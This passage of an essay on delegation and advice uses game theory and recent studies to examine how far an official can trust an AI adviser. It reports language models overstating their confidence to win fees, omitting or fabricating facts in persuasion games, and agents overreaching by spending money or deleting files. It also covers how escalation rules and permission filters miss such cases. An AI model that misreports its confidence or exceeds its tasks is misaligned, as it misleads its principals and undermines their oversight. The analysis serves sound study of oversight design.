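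Suppose b = 0.1 and the principal believes any figure the adviser gives her. When the need is 0.50, he gets the outcome he wants by reporting 0.60. But she knows about the gap, so she would subtract 0.1 from every report. If he expects that, he reports 0.70, and she has to subtract 0.2. No fixed correction works, because he always gains by adding 0.1 more than he expects her to subtract.

A vaguer message can still be credible, because exaggerating it would raise her spending by a large amount, which he may not want. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.3. She spends 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, when she hears "low", and 0.65 when she hears "high". If the need is 0.20, he would like her to spend 0.30. "Low" gets him 0.15 too little and "high" gets him 0.35 too much, so he tells the truth. If the need is exactly 0.30, he would like her to spend 0.40,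 and either message leads her to spend 0.25 more or less than that. He therefore prefers to say "low" when the need is below 0.30 and "high" when it is above, as she expects.

A boundary at 0.5 would be more useful to her, but he would misreport needs just below it. With a need of 0.45 he would want 0.55. She would spend 0.25 if he said "low" and 0.75 if he said "high", so he would say "high". Three categories are also impossible. At any boundary, the spending he wants is b above the boundary, and this amount must be halfway between the middles of the categories on either side. Each category must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it, which is 0.4 here. Three categories would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale.

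An equilibrium of the game is a pair of habits, one for each side, that neither side would gain by changing. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the scale into categories like these. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and corrected the proof. There is always an equilibrium with a single category, in which the engineer's messages carry no information and the commissioner ignores them.

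### Letting the adviser choose

If the commissioner decides without advice, she spends 0.5 and her expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If she listens to the engineer's two credible messages, it is 0.031. If she hands him the decision, he spends 0.1 too much every time, and her loss is 0.010. The square roots of these figures give the typical error in money: about €29 million if she decides alone, €18 million if she listens and €10 million if he decides.

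Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds generally. A principal does better to hand over the decision than to keep it and listen to the adviser, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. The table makes the same comparison for other gaps.

| Preference gap b | Most categories he can credibly use | Her loss if she listens and decides | Her loss if he decides |
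|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The commissioner gets less information from the engineer if she keeps the power to correct him. If the need is 0.95, he says "high" and she spends 0.65, an error three times as large as any he would have made. Letting him decide has the greatest proportional advantage when the gap is small. At b = 0.01, her loss is about 33 times as large if she takes his advice and decides herself as it is if he decides. The result also holds when losses are measured by plain distance instead of squared error. At b = 0.1, her loss would then be 0.25 if she decides without advice, 0.145 if she decides with it, and 0.10 if he decides.

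The engineer is also worse off because he isn't believed. His expected loss is 0.041 when she keeps the decision, but it would be 0.010 if he could commit to reporting the truth.

The handover fails if the principal keeps the formal authority and merely promises to sign what the adviser proposes. When the need is 0.50, he proposes 0.60. She can work out the need from his proposal, and is then tempted to spend only 0.50. Once he expects that, his proposals become vague again. A principal too busy to reconsider proposals, like the overloaded one in Aghion and Tirole's model, avoids this problem without promising anything.

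### Ceilings, vetoes and the limits of the result

The principal can let the engineer decide and still limit what he may spend. With b = 0.1, the best simple limit is a ceiling of 0.9, which lowers her loss from 0.010 to about 0.0087. A ceiling helps more when b is larger. At b = 0.3, she would rather decide alone than give him full freedom, but a ceiling of 0.7 cuts her loss to 0.054, compared with 0.083 if she decides alone.

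Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. In one example, the need is 0.55, and the existing budget of 0.50 stays in force if the commissioner rejects the engineer's proposal. With a free hand, the engineer would spend 0.65. If he proposes that and she can work out the need, she rejects it, because 0.50 is closer to 0.55. He therefore proposes 0.71, as he would if the need were 0.61, and she accepts because 0.71 would then be slightly better for her than 0.50. She ends up 0.16 above the need, instead of 0.10 if she had delegated. Once she expects such exaggeration, she can no longer infer the need from proposals near 0.71. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes how general the finding is and presents a model in which delegation is not better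 than a veto. Whether the commissioner should keep a veto therefore depends on details such as what happens after a rejection.

The main result assumes that the principal knows the adviser's bias, as Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*. If the bias depends on facts that only the adviser knows, she may learn more from his messages, and either delegating or keeping the decision can be better. Keeping the decision and listening to him may also be better if she has information of her own or his knowledge is incomplete. The result also assumes that the adviser loses nothing by lying. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, showed that if he does lose something, his messages can carry more information and keeping the decision becomes more attractive.

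Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested the choice with people in a laboratory. A manager had to pick one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid her 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid her 10 and him 120, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The manager could listen to the worker and decide herself, or let him decide, with or without forbidding some projects. If the conflict arises 40 per cent of the time, a manager who delegates can expect to earn 60 with no restrictions and 70 if she forbids the worker's favourite, because he then picks the compromise.

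Managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But their choice to delegate was not clearly related to how well interests matched, and they often kept the decision themselves. Keeping it hurt them less than the standard theory would suggest, because workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted mainly when they did not. Their messages therefore carried more information than the simplest equilibria predict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of trusting managers may be enough to explain this, because they give even calculating workers a reason to keep their messages informative.

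### When the human reviewer has the bias

Rules that keep a human in charge of an algorithm's output create a related problem, since the human may be the biased one. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models an organisation whose algorithm makes a prediction everyone can see. The organisation can act on the prediction or pass the case to an employee who has further information but may want something different. One of Xu's examples is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a social worker sees a computed risk score before deciding whether to investigate a report.

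In an example with invented figures, the county wants an investigation whenever the chance of harm exceeds 20 per cent. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and opens one only above 50 per cent. He has notes from a telephone call, which are right 80 per cent of the time. If the score puts a case at 30 per cent, alarming notes raise the estimate to 63 per cent and reassuring notes lower it to 10 per cent, so he does what the county would have done with the same notes. If the score is 60 per cent, reassuring notes lower the estimate to 27 per cent, and he closes a case the county would still have investigated. With alarming notes, both would investigate, so his review of these cases can only make decisions worse by the county's standard.

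Xu proves that delegating a decision to an employee improves on using the algorithm alone only if the employee's information could lead him to choose either action, and the organisation would agree with his choice each time if it saw the same information. A better-informed reviewer can therefore be worse. For example, a social worker with no notes would have investigated every case scored at 60 per cent.

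Xu also shows that an informative score can make outcomes worse. Suppose all cases start at 30 per cent and a score splits them into two equal groups, at 15 and 45 per cent. Alarming notes then raise a low-scored case only to 41 per cent, so the social worker doesn't investigate it. If the county gains 1 from catching a case of harm and loses 0.2 on each investigation, it averages 0.164 per case without the score and 0.133 with it, even if it makes the best choice for each group between deciding itself and leaving the decision to him.

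These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Xu's model covers only yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that the organisation knows the employee's bias and how good his information is, and that he combines the evidence perfectly. Xu suggests that the results may explain why people working with accurate algorithms often do worse than expected, but does not estimate anyone's bias from data. A new flood commissioner has almost no information that her adviser lacks, so in this model her review cannot improve on the adviser's recommendation, and it makes decisions worse if her priorities differ from the region's. The argument for keeping her in charge must therefore rest on something Xu leaves out, such as the possibility that the algorithm is biased.

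### Language models in the engineer's place

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave like Crawford and Sobel's adviser. The researchers gave each of eight models a value of θ, a preference gap and the payoff rule, and asked for one message to a decision-maker. The gap was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Some instructions stressed honesty, and others told the model to maximise its own payoff. The researchers used 200 values of θ for each combination and added some extra conditions, collecting 39,569 messages in total.

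Without further hints, the models generally reported an exact figure, equal to θ plus the gap, rather than a category. At a gap of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages from 0 (revealing nothing about θ) to 1 (revealing it completely). At a gap of 0.12, the models averaged 0.82, excluding a Llama model that often broke the required format. The most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

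A commissioner who knows the gap could subtract it from such reports and spend exactly θ. If the gap is 0.1 and she accepts the reported figure without adjusting it, she spends the amount the engineer would have chosen if allowed to decide, which is 0.1 too much. She has then unintentionally delegated the decision, regardless of her formal authority.

The models' openness may not reflect a commitment to honesty. The decision-maker in this test was a statistical procedure that learned from the data what each kind of message meant. With such a decision-maker, an adviser loses less by revealing θ than by using categories, for the same reason that the engineer would gain if he could commit himself to telling the truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that the experiment does not show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

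When the researchers told the models how many categories the equilibrium has, four newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, named a correct category in 20 to 99 per cent of messages. The other four almost never did. The formula is standard and was probably in the training data, so the models may have been recalling rather than calculating. The planned analysis at first missed this result because it treated labels such as "Interval 7" as the number 7. The researchers found the mistake by checking the messages directly.

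Language models do conceal and invent things in other games. *Verification Required* (2026) had models try to persuade one another, and classified the senders' tactics as omission, exaggeration and fabrication, among others. Under a disclosure rule, a Grok model largely stopped fabricating but began to reveal only the favourable attributes. In theory, a sceptical listener can defeat selective disclosure by assuming the worst about anything the adviser leaves out. She can do this only if she knows what the adviser could have disclosed, and a commissioner who has never seen a levee file doesn't know what it could contain.

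Crawford and Sobel's categories arise only because the engineer anticipates how the commissioner will correct him. As Park found, an AI system may lean one way because of its training. If it doesn't also adjust its messages to how an official reads them, its advice would be biased but still precise, which is better for the official than the theory predicts. But training could produce that adjustment without anything like intent. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which programs learned to play the game by trial and error. The programs' messages tended to become less informative as the gap grew. A vendor that trained its system on whether officials accepted its recommendations might get a similar result.

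### When the principal does not know the gap

Correcting for an adviser's bias can do more harm than the bias itself. Suppose a vendor's update changes a system that reported 0.1 too much into one that reports 0.1 too little. If the commissioner keeps subtracting 0.1, she spends 0.2 too little and her loss is 0.04, compared with 0.01 if she had made no correction.

To measure the gap, she would have to compare the reports with what the levees turned out to need. If each comparison is off by about 0.3 for unrelated reasons, the average over 20 decisions has a standard error of about 0.07, so she could barely tell a gap of 0.1 from no gap.

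Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask what a decision-maker can do if she does not know whether an AI system is for or against her. In their example, she knows that a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it does not, and not treating is worth 0. With no more information, she treats nobody. She then gives the system an attribute that splits the patients into two groups, one with 40 per cent of them and the other with 60 per cent, and asks how the attribute relates to who benefits.

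In the best case, the patients who benefit are exactly those in the smaller group, the system reports this, and she gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients benefit, but the system reports that two thirds of the larger group benefit and nobody in the smaller group does. This false report is consistent with everything she knows, because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, and her only alternative were to ignore the system, she should use it only if she thought the best case more than 60 per cent likely.

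The commissioner can limit the damage by restricting the information the system gets about each case. Suppose she knows that 25 per cent of levees are unsound, and gives the system only an attribute that picks out 1 per cent of them all. The system cannot convince her that most of the other 99 per cent are unsound, because that would contradict the 25 per cent figure. A false report can therefore cause needless repairs to at most 1 per cent of levees. The protection is weaker when close to half of all levees are unsound, because a false report could then justify repairing either group. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that she should reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need, and leave all other cases in one pool.

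This is difficult to apply to an adviser that already holds forty years of records. The region could restrict the system's access when installing it, but would lose much of the local knowledge that made the system worth having. The commissioner also needs a total that did not come from the adviser. The worst case is also extreme, since it assumes a system that knows the truth and whose goals are opposed to hers, not one that would spend 10 per cent more.

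### Confidence claims and repeated dealings

Crawford and Sobel's engineer gives advice once. If he had to come back next year, a bad reputation might reduce his influence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines whether reputation keeps an AI system honest about how likely it is to succeed. In the model, a user can do a task herself at a cost, or pay an AI system a smaller fee to attempt it. The system knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It earns the fee even if it fails. The user does not know how honest or able the system is, and she sees a result only when she uses it.

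Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game that Arghal and colleagues solved. If the principal believed that every report was honest, she would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck. The adviser could then falsely claim confidence and earn the fee without harming its reputation. When one failure could make her stop trusting the adviser, in equilibrium it makes false claims more often the more honest and able she thinks it is, because she excuses failures more readily. When her trust is strong enough to survive a failure, the adviser always claims high confidence.

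Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the system's role and told it the true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When the researchers simply asked how confident it was, its stated confidence averaged 29 percentage points higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong. In the game, that difference fell to 14 points, and accuracy among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 per cent fell from 86.8 to 74.0 per cent.

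This is much worse for the user than the exaggeration that Hasani Balyani and colleagues found. She can remove a constant excess of 0.1 by subtracting it, but she can't separate a true "high" from a false one that way. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest system. About 71 per cent of that loss comes from missing information, which even a user who knew exactly how the system misreported could not recover.

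The two experiments reward different things. An adviser with a preference gap of 0.1 still benefits when spending follows the need, whereas a system that earns a fee for every task benefits whenever the user says yes. The confidence results come from a single language model whose instructions mentioned the fee, so they do not show that commercial systems inflate their confidence in ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues argue that such an incentive can arise without a developer intending it, since training on human feedback can also produce flattery and deception.

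Reputation also depends on somebody seeing the failures. A software engineer finds out within hours whether the AI system's code runs, so she can adjust her trust after every task. The commissioner may never see how the adviser's forecasts turn out, and her successor would need a record of them to hold the adviser accountable.

### Accurate facts in misleading words

In all these models, a message matters only for what it reveals about the facts. People also react to emphasis and tone, so an adviser can mislead them without saying anything false or wanting a different outcome than they do. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered sample questions from the United States medical licensing examination, read an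 analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answers. The researchers collected 939 responses.

The analyses raised accuracy overall, from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81 per cent of cases. The rate was 2.4 per cent for GPT-5.1, zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.6 per cent for a small open model. One participant had correctly taken a patient's report of good hearing as a reason not to treat his earwax, but changed their answer after the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9 per cent of the explanations that the researchers coded, participants deferred to the analysis as an expert or reliable source.

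The 2.81 per cent figure overstates the effect of wording, because it includes cases in which the language model's answer was wrong. Stronger evidence comes from 19 cases in which a participant read an analysis with the correct answer and still switched to an incorrect one. Even these participants may have changed their minds only because the experiment prompted them to think again. The initial accuracy of participants also suggests that many were not practising doctors.

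To separate wording from content, Cheng and colleagues had the language models write from the same set of facts and showed the results to two simulated readers. Both readers were DeepSeek-V3.1, with one instructed to weigh evidence by the rules of probability and the other to show common human biases. With text by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the probabilistic reader got 80.1 per cent of questions right and the biased reader 74.0. With text by GPT-5.1, the figures were 92.3 and 91.9 per cent. If real readers behave similarly, misleading wording is mostly a fault of weaker models. The commissioner may still be more exposed to it than the study's participants, because they answered each question themselves before seeing the analysis, while she will usually read the adviser's briefing before forming a view.

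## Which questions and options reach the principal

In the models of advice so far, the commissioner could spend any amount and lacked only the knowledge to choose well. An adviser that controls the list of options can change her decision even if she knows everything it knows.

### What a right to refuse is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that the district's voters can accept or reject but not change. If they reject it, spending goes to a *fallback* level that the law fixes in advance. The official wants the largest budget he can get, perhaps because he believes the schools need it.

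Suppose the flood commissioner wants to spend €50 million on levees this year and her adviser favours €90 million. If she rejects its proposal, spending stays at 20. She minds each million above 50 as much as each million below it, so 80 would be as bad for her as 20. The adviser proposes slightly less than 80, and she accepts. If rejecting the proposal left spending at 45, she would accept nothing above 55.

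| Spending if she refuses (€ million) | Spending after the adviser's best proposal | Distance from the 50 she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | just under 80 | 30 |
| 45 | just under 55 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 (it proposes no change) | 10 |

With a fallback of 20, she ends up about as far from 50 as if she had refused. Her right to refuse protects her from anything worse than the fallback, but it gets her almost nothing better.

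Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, because a refusal then no longer closes the schools. They called this conclusion seemingly perverse. In the same way, if the region let the flood office spend €45 million without the commissioner's signature, the budget would end up near €55 million. If she had to approve every euro, a refusal would leave the office with nothing, and she would sign for €90 million. Romer and Rosenthal also discussed zero-base budgeting, where an agency must justify its whole budget each year and not only the increase. In their model, this strengthens the agency if a refusal really would leave it with no money.

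Oregon later provided a test. Its school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. This limit was based on the district's 1916 spending and was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" rule let districts spend at least as much as in the previous year even if voters rejected the proposed budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the rule sharply reduced officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Two of the three researchers had built the model, and other things may have changed in Oregon at the same time, but the prediction was published nine years before the rule took effect.

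Rosenthal, in *The Setter Model* (1990), warned that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". One restriction is that it covers only a single vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the proposer make successive proposals, with each accepted proposal becoming the fallback for the next vote. Under fairly general conditions, the proposer then gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the legislators look ahead. This result concerns groups, in which different majorities can approve different steps. A single commissioner with stable aims is safer, because every step has to leave her at least as well off as the one before. A seven-member flood board in her place might not have that protection.

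The model also assumes that the principal knows what will happen if she refuses. Lupia (1992) studied voters who are unsure what the proposer wants, and assumed that they know the status quo better than the new proposal. That is reasonable for voters who have lived with the status quo. The commissioner, however, relies on the adviser's briefing to learn what condition the levees will be in if she does nothing. If a refusal would actually leave €45 million of work in place but the adviser reports only €20 million, she will approve a proposal of almost €80 million. She therefore has good reason to get her account of the fallback from someone other than the adviser that drafts the proposal.

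### Options the adviser does not offer

Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters, the commissioner can amend a proposal. If she only had to change "80" to "50", the adviser's advantage would disappear. Romer and Rosenthal trace the official's power to "barriers to entry" in drawing up alternatives. The law creates that barrier for the voters, while the commissioner faces it because she doesn't know enough to write a €50 million programme herself, which means listing which levees to repair and which to leave.

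The principal can ask the adviser to write the plan. A superintendent might take weeks over a plan he disliked, but an AI system can produce one in a minute. That speed helps her only with options she thinks to request, and buying out a hamlet was not one of them. The system must also support the option she asks about.

Park examined that second condition and used the term *behavioural feasible set* for the range of recommendations an organisation can obtain from an AI system after the vendor has trained it. The organisation and its staff can move the recommendation within that range, but only the vendor can widen the range.

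Park represents the limit as a budget for how far the system's answers can move from their default, measured in *nats*, a unit of information. Suppose a system recommends the cautious option in 90 per cent of runs when nobody pressures it. Bringing it to an even split takes at least 0.51 nats. The minimum rises to 1.61 nats if it starts at 99 per cent, and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent. Systems that recommend caution 90 and 99.9 per cent of the time would look much alike in ordinary use, but the second needs a budget more than five times as large to reach an even split.

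The reversal rates Park measured varied by subject. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, business pressure reversed the small OpenAI model's recommendation in 78 per cent of tests and the small Anthropic model's in 11 per cent. It never reversed either model's recommendation on physical safety or honesty. An organisation could therefore find that a question is open to business pressure with one vendor's model but already settled with another's, without its own staff having had any part in settling it.

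Park also asked the open Llama model to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the vendor's final training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. Afterwards it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. The weights it gave the groups were about as unequal as before, so the training had replaced one order of priority with another. A flood adviser with a similar order among farmers, townspeople and taxpayers would probably develop some kinds of plan more readily than others.

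That last step goes beyond the evidence. Park named both options in every dilemma, so the experiment does not show which options a system leaves out when it writes the list itself. Park also had to infer the limits from the models' behaviour. The practical advice still holds, which is to test what a system will recommend in each area before relying on it and to repeat the tests after every update. Park conjectures that organisations may prefer to hand contested decisions to an AI system because its training rules out some answers and spares them an argument. They might then lose the ability to settle such arguments themselves.

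### What a briefing is about

Even a complete set of options reaches the commissioner as a summary, and somebody has to choose what the summary covers. In 1958, the organisation theorists March and Simon coined the term *uncertainty absorption* for passing on a conclusion instead of the evidence for it. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, ask which conclusions an adviser can credibly pass on when the principal has time for only a few.

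Their example of a firm with two products works equally well for two flood districts, A and B. The commissioner must set a budget for each and can take in only one figure. Her engineer knows the right budget for both, and they agree on what "right" means, so they have no preference gap. They differ only in which mistakes they mind most. The commissioner cares mainly about district A, where the hospital is, and the engineer cares mainly about getting the total right.

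Suppose she asks for the right budget for A and uses the answer for A alone. Whenever B needs more than usual, the engineer will overstate A's needs, because a larger budget for A brings the total closer to what he wants, so she cannot trust his figure. If she instead uses his one figure to set the total, he has no reason to distort it. He can also report truthfully on the difference between the two budgets. Lipnowski and Ravid find that, in general, the adviser's priorities determine which issues the two can discuss, and the principal's priorities have no effect.

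The commissioner can lose a lot. Suppose knowing both budgets exactly would be worth 100 to her, 98 of it from A and 2 from B, and the two needs vary independently by similar amounts. Knowing the total removes half of her uncertainty about each district, which is worth 50. An engineer who shared her priorities could report A's budget, worth 98. But the two of them could also settle into a habit of discussing B's, worth 2, so Lipnowski and Ravid conclude that a like-minded adviser is not always the safer choice.

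Their principal has to decide in advance how to read the figure, and the adviser cannot warn her that something else has become urgent, as an adviser can in a real briefing. The argument also depends on the adviser distorting figures strategically, which the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly did not do. An AI system asked directly about district A might simply answer, but the commissioner would still have to know to ask about A.

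### Who handles which problem

Many questions never reach a briefing because somebody lower down settles them. The economist Luis Garicano explained why organisations work this way in his 2000 theory of *knowledge hierarchies*, in which workers solve routine problems and pass the exceptions to people who know more and whose time is scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) builds on a simple version, in which each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1 and a person solves every problem up to their own level of knowledge.

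A technician at level 0.8, for instance, repairs eight of every ten faulty pumps and refers the other two. If an expert can handle 20 pumps a week and each technician sees ten, the expert can support ten technicians, but only two if they refer every pump.

An AI system can help a worker solve harder problems, or it can solve some problems alone, and either way fewer questions get passed up the hierarchy. Ferreira and Li credit Ide and Talamàs (2025) with first adding AI to this framework. They also cite research by Babina and colleagues, who found from CVs and job advertisements that firms adopting AI employed more junior staff and fewer middle managers. Finally, they summarise a theoretical model by Zhong (2025) in which the best place for an AI system is typically at the end of the chain, as the final decision-maker. The best placement in that model depends on whether a reviewer corrects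 more errors than she introduces.

In Garicano's hierarchy, the people at the top know the most. The flood commissioner, however, knows less than the adviser below her, so a case's difficulty is a poor reason to send it to her. A hard calculation about seepage should stay with the adviser. Deciding whether to flood forty farms to protect a town may be technically simple, but the region appointed her to make that kind of decision.

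### An escalation rule and the cases it misses

A better rule compares what her attention could achieve with what it costs. The adviser should refer a case when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the commissioner would decide otherwise after studying the case, L is the loss if the adviser's decision stands when she would have decided otherwise, and c is the cost of her attention, including the work she puts aside.

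Suppose c is €2,000. For opening a flood gate, p might be 1 per cent and L €1 million, so pL is €10,000 and the case should go to her. For a disputed invoice, p might be 30 per cent and L €3,000, so pL is €900 and the adviser should settle it. An adviser that referred whatever it was least certain about would send her the invoice and open the gate without asking her.

The rule has a weakness if the adviser estimates p from her past decisions. Each time she signs without reading, the estimate falls, and she receives fewer cases. A commissioner who signs everything without reading it would eventually receive no cases, even if she would have changed many of the decisions had she understood them.

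A worse problem arises when the adviser is confident and wrong. Suppose it handles 1,000 repair decisions a year, and each wrong decision, meaning one that a fully informed commissioner would have made differently, costs €50,000. With c still at €2,000, under the rule the adviser refers every case in which p is above 4 per cent. It puts p at about 50 per cent in 20 cases and at 1 per cent in the other 980. The commissioner studies the 20 and reverses ten, which saves €500,000 and takes €40,000 worth of her time.

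The adviser is wrong in 30 of the 980 cases it settles. A contractor may have copied old inspection results into new forms for years, so the records show no problem. None of these 30 decisions reaches her, and together they cost €1.5 million, three times what her review saved.

Nothing she sees would make her suspicious, because in the cases that reach her the adviser reported about even odds and was wrong half the time, so its confidence appears well calibrated. Referring 20 more cases would uncover, on average, less than one more error, because the adviser is equally confident about all 980 cases it did not refer. She would need a check that ignores the adviser's confidence, such as a random audit of those cases.

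Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured the same weakness in working software. Yan built a program that stands between an AI agent and the tools it uses, such as email or banking services. A language model sorts the tools by what they can do, for example spend money or delete something, and the user's rules then allow an action, forbid it or require the program to ask first. When Yan simulated rules that forbade each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped.

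Sending the uncertain classifications to the user reduced this figure only to 11 per cent and raised the rate of needless interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. Just 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, and most of the classifier's mistakes remained. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so an ordinary selection would probably produce fewer errors.

### Rules written in advance

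If the adviser cannot reliably choose which cases to refer, the principal might write the rule herself before any case arises. Yan tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For instance, the assistant tried to read recent bank transactions, buy a $25 lounge pass and permanently delete an old timesheet.

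One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, each member of the third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

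| How the assistant got permission | Participants | Share of overreach blocked | Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant decides every action | 34 | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| Language model filters, participant decides the rest | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participant writes rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than deciding every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the filter. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

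The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them later. Of the 148 acts of overreach that went ahead in this group, the participants had personally approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every act of overreach without blocking anything useful, but even there 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

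It is less clear why they approved so much when the prompts came. Selection may explain some of it, because people who wrote "never" took their own refusals out of the count, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. It cannot explain all of it, because 60 per cent of overreach still went ahead in this group, counting every rule and every prompt, against 40 per cent among those who decided everything. The result also holds without the most debatable item, a telephone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group approved. Without it, the approval rates are about 32, 40 and 61 per cent.

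Yan suggests that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but commits the user to nothing. Writing a rule may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so the group with the weakest protection had no more reason to worry than the others.

The study is limited because the day was a simulation with nothing at stake and the rules were very broad. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group with written rules, which weakens the random assignment, although the gap was slightly larger among the 94 participants who joined before that change. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. A commissioner could write narrower rules, such as one that forbids opening the gates above a named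 town without her order. An instruction to "ask me about anything important" would leave her deciding case by case on the adviser's description, as Yan's participants did.

### What a chief executive tells the board

In the cases so far, the adviser decides what to refer to the principal. The principal's subordinates also decide what to pass on, and having their own AI adviser can change what they choose. Ferreira and Li study this using the example of a chief executive and her company's board. The board has the right to dismiss her, but it hears about a difficult deal only if she asks for help with it.

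In the model, the chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. If she fails, she can take it to the board, whose help would probably make the deal succeed and earn her a bonus. But asking for help reveals that she could not assess the deal alone, and an independent board may replace her. The owners choose how independent the board is. They want it to dismiss weak executives, but if it does so too readily, executives will never bring it their problems.

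The values that Ferreira and Li use in their charts show the effect of AI. If a successful deal is worth 1, the bonus is 0.04, keeping her job is worth 0.048 to her, and a deal she could not assess succeeds 60 per cent of the time with the board's help. If the board would dismiss her half the time after she asks for that help, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.048 = 0.048. Keeping quiet is also worth 0.048, because she keeps the job but gets no bonus, so she is just willing to ask.

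If she has a private AI adviser that can solve 20 per cent of the problems she cannot, keeping quiet becomes worth 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.048 = 0.056, so she stops asking the board. The board never hears about the deal, and the deal's chance of success falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The AI is a worse adviser than the board, but she prefers it because consulting it does not endanger her job.

Ferreira and Li expect the owners to respond by making the board friendlier. With these values, the chance of dismissal after a request for help falls from 50 to about 28 per cent, and the bonus falls to about 0.033. The chief executive then asks for help again. The board hears as much as before but is only a little over half as likely to act on what it hears, so weak executives stay longer. The chief executive gains nothing overall, because the lower pay offsets the safer job.

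In this example, the firm loses only about 0.1 per cent of its expected profit. If the system makes the chief executive herself 1.5 times as capable, the chance of dismissal falls further, to about 23 per cent, but profit is roughly 9 per cent higher than with no AI, because she needs help less often. Ferreira and Li find that giving the directors AI as well weakens the effect on monitoring, but reverses it only if the technology helps the directors considerably more than it helps her.

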